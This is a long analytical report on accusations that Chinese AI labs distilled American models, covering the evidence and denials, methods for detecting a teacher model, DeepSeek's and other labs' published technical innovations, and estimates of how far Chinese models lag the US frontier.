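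In the same finding, the committees also complain that American data-labelling companies are supplying training data to Chinese developers. This data consists of examples and judgements written by people, so buying it is not distillation, and American labs buy it too. In a draft report that April, the Select Committee had also given the accused companies some credit, describing DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as having "prioritized lightweight, compute-efficient models" instead of replicating the huge systems of American firms, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

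According to the foreword, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview, so Zhipu apparently reached a comparable level in this one important skill without training on that model's outputs.

But Zhipu may not have managed alone. Anthropic says that before this release Zhipu wrote its own hacking exercises from public databases of software flaws, then had another American lab's best model solve them and used an older Claude model to grade the results. The case shows how copying and original work mix, since Zhipu had to design the exercises but an American model supplied many of the solutions. Measuring how much those solutions contributed would require a version of the model trained without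 them, and nobody has published one.

### The Chinese replies

Beijing denies the charge altogether. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and the commerce ministry's reply to the Ding sanctions was just as broad. These denials are inconsistent with the evidence on individual companies, but the claim that Chinese progress as a whole depends on extraction is almost as general.

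The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo in February. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times on Anthropic's September accusations, includes no reply from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Xiaomi. A company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing, so silence isn't an admission. But the companies know what they trained on, and an innocent one could rebut a specific accusation by showing outsiders its training data.

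DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In accompanying material, the company said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to pretrain V3, the model underlying R1, contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately added such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

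This denial doesn't cover every use of an American model to filter data or grade answers, which is part of what OpenAI alleged, and it can't cover anything DeepSeek did afterwards. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's reasoning. He added that other groups had got good results with the same method, which suggested that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to. His point is a good reason to doubt that the first R1 depended on copied work, but it doesn't cast doubt on the counts from July 2026.

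American officials and analysts sometimes read DeepSeek's publications as an admission of copying. In congressional testimony, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute wrote that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and that one of its papers described using external data to improve the model. "External data" could include a rival's answers, but it could also include ordinary web pages or solutions that people wrote, and readers can't tell from the phrase alone which DeepSeek used.

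The critics also charge that American labs built their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's February accusation alongside the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. American labs also distil one another's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models, according to Engadget. These are fair objections to the moral tone of the accusations, and they show that distillation is not unique to Chinese labs, but they have no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what Anthropic says.

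### Looking for traces of a teacher

Outsiders can't inspect the account records, but they can test the finished models. A model trained on another model's output sometimes picks up that model's common phrases, and even its name, along with its skills. Soon after DeepSeek released V3, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT.

The most systematic attempt to measure such oddities is *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, which Lee, Zhou and colleagues presented at the 2025 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In one test, they used prompts designed to break down a model's usual behaviour and tried to get it to contradict the facts about who had made it. In the other, they measured how closely different models' answers resembled an OpenAI model's in style, structure and content.

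Researchers found signs of heavy distillation in most of the well-known models they tested. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, so the test didn't separate American models from Chinese ones. It also didn't establish that a company had collected another model's answers itself. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online since 2022, and a model pretrained on a recent copy of the web can learn ChatGPT's name and manner from the many sentences in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT.

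In their results, base models showed more signs of distillation than models that had gone through the later stages of training, which fits this innocent explanation rather well. If the traces came mainly from answers collected for fine-tuning, one would expect the opposite. But the result isn't decisive, because some developers also mix machine-written text into pretraining on purpose, and fine-tuning usually teaches a model its correct name.

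Tests of style have the same weakness. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that its classifier attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI. But it had trained the classifier on text from only four families of models, none of them DeepSeek's. R1's style could be closer to OpenAI's than to the other three for many reasons, including training on the same web pages.

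A change in a model's style over time is harder to explain as a coincidence or a product of ordinary web data. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, Sam Paech, a developer who runs a creative-writing benchmark, noticed that the model's preferred words had moved away from OpenAI's and towards those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The web hadn't filled up with Gemini's prose in the four months since R1's release, so deliberate training on Gemini's answers is a more natural explanation. The agencies later listed Gemini 2.5 among the teacher models, and it had come out in time for the update. Still, as the early imitations of ChatGPT showed, a shared style is weak evidence about where a model's abilities came from.

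Only the American companies can make a better test possible. Anthropic knows which answers it gave to the suspicious accounts, and many of those answers have never appeared on the web. An open-weight model trained on them should assign them higher probabilities than similar answers that Claude gave to other users, and researchers could measure the difference directly. The method would work best if the developer had used the answers several times in fine-tuning, and it could miss answers that the developer had rewritten first. Even a clear match would only prove that the model was trained on the answers. But a Chinese or European laboratory could then check the accusation for itself instead of having to take it on trust.

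## What have Chinese labs worked out for themselves?

Even a complete record of the answers Chinese labs collected from Claude and ChatGPT would leave much of their work unexplained, because a model's answers don't show how its developer designed the network, spread the training over thousands of chips, or used the model's mistakes to adjust its weights. A lab has to invent these methods, read about them, hire someone who knows them, or steal them.

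A lab can now also use a rival's model to help write its training software, as Anthropic says Alibaba did with Claude in 2026. Such help can't explain much of DeepSeek's best-known work, which dates from 2024, when coding assistants were far weaker. DeepSeek has published enough detail for outsiders to judge what was new.

### A smaller memory for attention

A language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. To do this quickly, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache: a key, for matching it with later tokens, and a value, containing the information passed to them. Each layer of the network makes the comparison in dozens of parallel units called heads, so the cache for a long document can fill a chip's memory.

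Earlier methods saved space by making several heads share a key and a value, but this made the models somewhat worse, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores a short summary of each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

$$c_t = W_{\text{down}}\,h_t \qquad k_t = W^{K}_{\text{up}}\,c_t \qquad v_t = W^{V}_{\text{up}}\,c_t$$

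Here *h* is the network's full description of token *t*, a list of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek's V3 model, and *c* is the summary, which has only 512. The *W*s are grids of weights set during training, so training also determines what the summary leaves out. Every head still gets its own key and value. The usual way of marking a token's position doesn't work with this compression, so V3 stores another 64 numbers to mark it.

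V3 therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, which takes about 70 kilobytes at two bytes per number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 327 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. A document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in the Llama model.

Zhao and colleagues work for DeepSeek, and their comparison overstates the benefit of latent attention a little, because some of Llama's extra memory use comes from its 126 layers. Per layer, latent attention uses slightly more than a quarter as much memory, which is still a big saving for a company serving many customers at once. *LIMINAL* (2025), an outside study of the hardware limits on running models, also attributes V3's much smaller cache to this design.

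DeepSeek couldn't have learned this from ChatGPT's answers, because the words give no sign of how the model stores its keys.

### V3 and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which much of the network consists of small subnetworks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the Llama model, which uses all of its weights for every token.

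Experts were an old idea, but DeepSeek made them smaller and more numerous, and found a better way to spread work among them. If the router keeps sending work to the same few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a routing bias, which it lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when the expert is underused.

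Suppose a token can go to one more expert and scores 0.60 for expert A and 0.58 for expert B. If A is overloaded and its bias has fallen to −0.05, its adjusted score is 0.55, so the token goes to B. The bias affects only this choice, and the weight given to B's output still depends on the original scores. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek says this worked better than relying on penalties alone, although it kept a very small penalty as a safeguard.

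DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy calculation in training V3, when 16 bits were normal. This halves the memory the numbers take up, but an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so rounding errors can ruin a long training run. Developers rescale the numbers to fit the available range, but one unusually large number can then force the small ones to round to almost zero. DeepSeek gave every group of 128 numbers its own scale, so an outlier harms only its own group. It also added up the results at higher precision to compensate for a limitation in Nvidia's chips.

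*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), an outside study of low-precision training, found no earlier method that used such small groups. It also called for more rigorous tests of whether new 8-bit methods match 16-bit training, because a method may work on one network and fail on another.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for China with slower links between chips to meet American export rules. DeepSeek wrote software that hides most of the delay by sending data for one batch while the chips calculate another. American labs mostly had faster links and so had less reason to develop such software, which makes it less likely that DeepSeek copied it from them.

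DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get its well-known figure of $5.576 million. The figure is believable as the cost of that run alone. To process 14.8 trillion tokens in that time, at 250 billion operations per token, each chip would have had to run at about 40% of its 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary for a large training run.

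The figure leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, as well as the earlier experiments that DeepSeek openly excluded. It also can't include the cost of training the early R1-series model whose reasoning was part of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's budget for all of V3's later training is only 5,000 chip-hours, and R1-Zero, one of the models in that series, took about 101,000.

### Grading attempts against one another

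DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Junxiao Song, a DeepSeek researcher, proposed the method.

In reinforcement learning, a score means little without some idea of how well the model was likely to do, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the score, and this model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO, which DeepSeek later used to train R1, does without the second model and uses the average score of a group of attempts as the prediction. It then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

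$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}\Big]$$

*G* is the number of attempts. *A*, the advantage, is an attempt's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, as in the earlier example of 16 attempts. The ratio *ρ* is the model's current probability of writing that attempt divided by its probability before the update. The "clip" function limits the reward for changing this ratio, and the last term penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

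If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The table shows a possible state partway through an update, with *ε* at 0.2 and the drift penalty left out.

| Attempt | Score | Advantage | Ratio *ρ* | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.2 (limited) |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 (limited) |
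| 4 | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |

Before the update, every ratio was 1 and the contributions cancelled out. The contributions now average +0.15, because the right attempts have become more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Making attempt 1 even more likely would add nothing to the average, which keeps the model from changing too much based on four attempts. DeepSeek set a much looser limit, *ε* = 10, for the first stage of R1's training.

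The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping the second model means a developer keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three. The main gains were in cost and convenience, and the change doesn't necessarily produce better answers. When DeepSeek compared the methods on mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but it came close after careful tuning.

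Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong can have an outsized effect on training. If 15 of 16 attempts are right, the standard deviation is so small that the single wrong attempt gets an advantage of −3.9, compared with −1 for each wrong attempt when half are wrong. Some later versions of the method leave out the division.

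### A model that learned to reason without examples

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, starting from V3's base model and skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions. It told the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program then awarded points for a correct answer and for following this format, regardless of how the model had reasoned.

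R1-Zero's best-known result is its rise to 77.9% on AIME. When it answered each problem several times and chose the most common answer, it scored 86.7%. On the hardest problems in the MATH test, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Its solutions also got longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times more common as the model checked its work more often.

DeepSeek then made R1, partly to get more readable answers. It took correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that R1 was much better at following instructions and at programming, but that R1-Zero did better on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). If R1's reasoning had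 come from worked examples copied from OpenAI, R1-Zero, which was trained without them, should have been clearly worse on these tests.

Guo and colleagues' paper is the peer-reviewed version of the one DeepSeek posted in January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the earlier version's AIME score as 71.0%. The higher score in the peer-reviewed version may come from longer training, because DeepSeek describes a jump late in the run, when it allowed longer answers. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reviewers got DeepSeek to say more about its data and safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

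The review didn't establish where all the data came from. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (April 2025) had described R1-Zero's training questions as coming from "unknown sources". DeepSeek later listed about 80,000 reasoning questions by subject, but its figures for the length of the run imply that R1-Zero was trained on more than 200,000 different ones, so the list is probably incomplete. DeepSeek hasn't published the questions themselves.

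R1-Zero's ability to reason also came partly from its base model. DeepSeek says the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that text came from ChatGPT via the web. But DeepSeek says V3's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. If that is right, the base model can't have learned o1's style of reasoning from web pages.

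Other groups soon got similar results. In January 2025 researchers at Berkeley trained a small model to check its own work in a number game for less than $30. That March a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the method on an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights. With plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on AIME, well below the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. After the team made several changes to the method, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The approach works, though DeepSeek's paper had left out details that affected the results.

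Most of these replications used Alibaba's Qwen models, so they are weaker evidence than they look. Researchers at the University of Washington found in 2025 that a Qwen mathematics model gained 21 points on the MATH benchmark when its answers were scored at random during training, compared with 29 when the scores were correct. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from random scores. The Qwen model evidently had much of the skill already, and almost any training could bring it out.

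### Later work from four labs

Moonshot's best-documented contribution concerns the optimiser, the rule that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of text. Nearly everyone used one called Adam. In 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, posted a more efficient alternative called Muon, but Moonshot found that in large models Muon could make attention scores grow until training became unstable. Moonshot therefore shrank the weights behind an attention head's scores whenever those scores passed a limit. Moonshot says it trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025 without any of the sudden jumps in error that can force a developer to go back and repeat part of a run.

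Kimi K2 also learned to use software tools from a large set of machine-generated practice tasks. A rival company's model could have been very useful here, because it can write such tasks, solve them and judge the solutions. Outsiders can't tell from the finished Kimi K2 how much of its skill with tools came from a rival's model.

Alibaba's researchers found a weakness in GRPO when they applied it to mixture-of-experts models. An update can change which experts handle a token, so the token's probability may jump for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. In July 2025 they proposed measuring the ratio *ρ* over the whole answer instead of token by token, and reported that this made training much more stable. Later that year, another paper by Alibaba's Qwen team won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The team compared about 30 ways of adding a gate to attention so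 that the model can turn down a head's output, and found that one simple version improved quality and stability.

DeepSeek also reduced the computation that long documents require. Latent attention makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with everything in it. In the V3.2 models of late 2025, a small scorer that uses little compute picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main network attends only to those. That is less than 2% of a 128,000-token document.

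Zhipu adopted this method for GLM-5 in February 2026. Zhipu's own contribution was mainly in training systems. Its software lets some chips keep generating attempts at long programming tasks while others update the model, so one slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest. This is useful engineering but less original than latent attention.

Most of these claims come from the companies themselves, and few outsiders can afford to test them at full scale. The best available check is whether competitors adopt a method, since a company is unlikely to risk an expensive training run on one that doesn't work.

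### Where the ideas and the people came from

Every one of these methods builds on published work, and much of that work is American.

| Chinese method | What it built on | Could a rival's answers have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Google's methods for sharing keys and values | No |
| V3's experts | Google's mixture-of-experts research, from 2017 on | No |
| V3's 8-bit training | Earlier 8-bit methods from Nvidia, Microsoft and others | No |
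| GRPO | OpenAI's PPO, from 2017 | No |
| R1-Zero's habit of checking its work | Written-out solutions on the web, plus automatic scoring | Partly |
| Kimi K2's optimiser | Jordan's Muon | No |
| Kimi K2's practice with tools | Models that write and judge tasks | Yes |

DeepSeek LLM, an early model the company released in November 2023, also largely followed the design of Llama. But American developers have used Chinese research too. Llama, like V3, marks the position of each token by a method that Jianlin Su and his colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published in 2021.

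The researchers' careers show less dependence on the United States than the table does. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half, 111, had studied and worked only in China, though 49 had spent some time at an American institution. Other Chinese companies may rely more on training abroad. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on language models with researchers at Google.

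Learning from American papers or at an American university isn't theft, and lockdown wouldn't stop it unless it also covered publishing and admissions. Most of the American work in the table had been public for years, so tighter security at the labs in 2024 would not have kept it from DeepSeek.

### Western companies that use Chinese work

DeepSeek's methods spread quickly because it published them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that R1 might have in some way inspired nearly all the 2025 research applying reinforcement learning to language models. The French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model with a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, and its Large 3 model closely follows the design of DeepSeek's V3.

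In July 2026 Thinking Machines, the American startup founded by Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company built it from scratch but used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training. Weijin Research (2026), in *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*, adds that Inkling borrows V3's mixture-of-experts architecture.

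According to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, Thinking Machines used the Kimi data only for an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning on Inkling. It then spent most of the remaining computing on reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. American companies accuse Chinese labs of following much the same recipe, but Moonshot had released its model for others to use. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling may have picked up some of Claude's habits indirectly.

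Cursor, the coding tool, relied on Moonshot more directly. In March 2026 users spotted references to Kimi in its new Composer 2 model, and the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the base model. On Cursor's own test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2 and behind GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

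Robinson's figure measures only cost, so it probably understates how much Cursor got from Moonshot. Doing that first quarter itself would have raised Cursor's computing bill by about a third, and it would also have needed people who knew how to pretrain a trillion-weight model. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing. Cursor used a Chinese model to get started and is now trying to do without it. Some Chinese labs have plausibly done the same with American models.

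### The case that this is only efficiency

Sceptics reply that Chinese labs have mostly found cheaper ways to get results that American labs got first. OpenAI showed that large language models were worth building, and later that having them reason at length was worth the expense. A lab that knows an approach works doesn't have to spend years on the alternatives, even if it writes all its own code.

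Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in January 2025. He thought V3 was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs, which he put at about a factor of four a year, and he found R1 less innovative than V3. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for export controls, but he acknowledged that V3 contained real inventions, singling out the smaller key-value cache and the way DeepSeek had extended mixture-of-experts.

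He is right that V3 didn't open a new direction, but "only efficiency" understates the importance of methods like these. A lab that halves the computing needed to train a model can use the same chips to train one that would otherwise have taken twice as much computing, and the computing saved in running a model can go into more reinforcement learning. Specialists count such methods among the algorithmic secrets that American labs most need to protect, so it would be inconsistent to treat them as minor when a Chinese lab develops them.

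The sceptics have a better point when they say that DeepSeek publishes its methods while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't, so comparing papers makes the Chinese labs look more inventive than they are. An American lab may have developed something like latent attention before May 2024 without disclosing it. In that case DeepSeek wasn't first, but unless the idea leaked, it still found the method independently, and better security at American labs can't prevent independent discovery.

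## How much of China's position does copying explain?

Chinese labs both invent and copy, so the useful question is how far behind they would be without copying. Researchers have measured the current lag several times, but nobody can observe this hypothetical one, and published estimates of it depend on many assumptions.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The most useful yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch assumes that each model has one level of capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. It then finds the values that best predict all the known scores:

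$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into months.

Percentages on a test are harder to convert into a time lag, because the gap between two models depends on the test's difficulty. With a steepness of 0.2, models at 150 and 158 would score 50% and 83% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but 98% and nearly 100% on one with a difficulty of 130. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but a gap like that could mean parity or a lag of many months.

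According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones.

At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months rather than four. The figures can differ because the frontier score rises in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored slightly less eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly more five months earlier, so any estimate of Kimi K2.6's lag between five and eight months is reasonable. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the usual pace.

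The gap narrowed sharply and then widened again. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts it at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025, based on a reading of Epoch's chart. Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted, so those campaigns can't explain it. The gap then widened during a year in which American agencies say large-scale copying was already under way. Chinese labs may still have copied earlier, since nobody was publishing counts in 2023 and 2024. Newcomers also tend to catch up quickly at first, and SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't establish causation.

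In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it upset estimates of a six-to-12-month lag. SCSP scores K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, at 163. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), gave K3 a preliminary 155.5 and Fable 5 160. On both sets of scores, K3 was about five points behind, or roughly four months. By November the lag seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

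All these figures measure the lag from the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. Forecasts of when Chinese models will match the best current American model give a longer lag. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. American labs also use new models internally before releasing them, so comparing released models understates their lead.

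### Why test scores can flatter a follower

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the public benchmarks, and it can choose which results to publish. Both practices make the lag look shorter than it is.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI put it eight months behind. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. On a set of abstract puzzles that developers can't download, V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus scored 63%. The US government has a stake in the answer, but CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek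 did badly.

Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. The Decoder reported that the model ranked first for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, but did poorly on the hardest mathematics. It came second on realistic office tasks in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, found it far behind at hacking.

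| Test | Kimi K3 | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end code (people's ratings) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Office tasks on private files (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Close to 90% (best models) |
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 (best models) |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (best models) |

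Artificial Analysis keeps the office tasks entirely private, so Moonshot can't have trained on them, and K3's good scores there reflect real skill. But in hacking, the skill that made Mythos famous, K3's results contradict the claim in Fortune (2026) that a Chinese developer had built a "Mythos-level" model months ahead of schedule.

The unevenness could come from copying or from a shortage of chips, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. A lab that learned from Claude would be best at what people use Claude for, but CNAS points out that a lab with few chips would produce the same pattern by devoting them to the skills that customers pay for.

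### What the lag would be without copying

How far behind would the best Chinese model be today if no Chinese lab had trained on American outputs without permission or used stolen secrets, but all of them could still read papers, download open models, hire people and get chips? Nobody has publicly traced an improvement in a Chinese model to stolen secrets, so the published estimates are mostly about distillation.

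Three estimates agree that following American labs roughly halves Chinese labs' lag. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap, now three to six months, could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reported. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months now and 13 to 14 if Chinese labs couldn't follow American ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, according to the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk cites IFP's work, so the three estimates are not all independent.

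80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, and its other figures show how that could work. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing as China, and researchers expect this alone to put China about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

$$\text{expected lag in months} \approx 3.25 \times \log_2(\text{American computing} \div \text{Chinese computing})$$

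Four times as many chips would be two doublings, or six and a half months, half of the 13. The result depends heavily on the ratio. At eight to one, the expected lag would be under ten months, and copying would have to explain only about three of them. At 32 to one, copying would have to explain nearly ten.

The estimates also cover different things. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream, and includes distillation, proven ideas, purchased datasets, blog posts, gossip and spying. If distillation alone had cut the lag from 13 months to six and a half, the other channels would have contributed nothing, which is hard to believe. The figure for distillation probably includes other effects that the difference in chips can't explain. Unauthorised distillation would then have shortened the lag by less than six and a half months, though perhaps still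 by several.

The effect would also change over time, because a lab that could no longer train on another model's answers would look for a substitute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that American labs in effect distil from people, by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for experts' written solutions. Beren, who works at an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs, thinks China has enough experts for its labs to do the same if they had to. If he is right, losing access to other models' answers would hurt Chinese labs most in the first months, then less as they paid experts for solutions.

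### Chips, ideas and people

A large part of the rival explanation is that Chinese labs have more good chips than the export rules suggest. Chips from American companies will supply about two thirds of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the legal limits. They get others from smugglers. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported in mid-2025 that $1 billion worth of banned chips had entered China since April.

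Renting is the biggest channel for restricted American chips. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but have let those companies rent them abroad. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

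If the 16-to-one ratio misses some of these chips, copying may explain less of China's position. But even the companies that rent are short of computing power, and benchmark scores don't show all the effects of that shortage. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025, it had to apologise for how slowly the model ran.

The computing needed to train a model to a given level also falls over time, so a follower needs less than the leader did. If it halves every eight months, a lab seven months behind can match a model with a little over half as much. But GPT-5 may have taken about 16 times as much training computing as Kimi K2 Thinking, which trailed it by between four and five points three months later. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Allowing for seven months of savings, other factors would still have to explain an almost ninefold difference.

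Knowing that something is possible saves effort too. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI cites this case and compares such breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once someone had done it. SemiAnalysis found that the time open models take to match the first closed model has halved with each new generation of AI. Someone familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under Heaven, for *The Imitation Trap*, that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

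Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could just copy other labs' results. Ideas also flow from China to the United States, so Chinese labs aren't the only ones that benefit.

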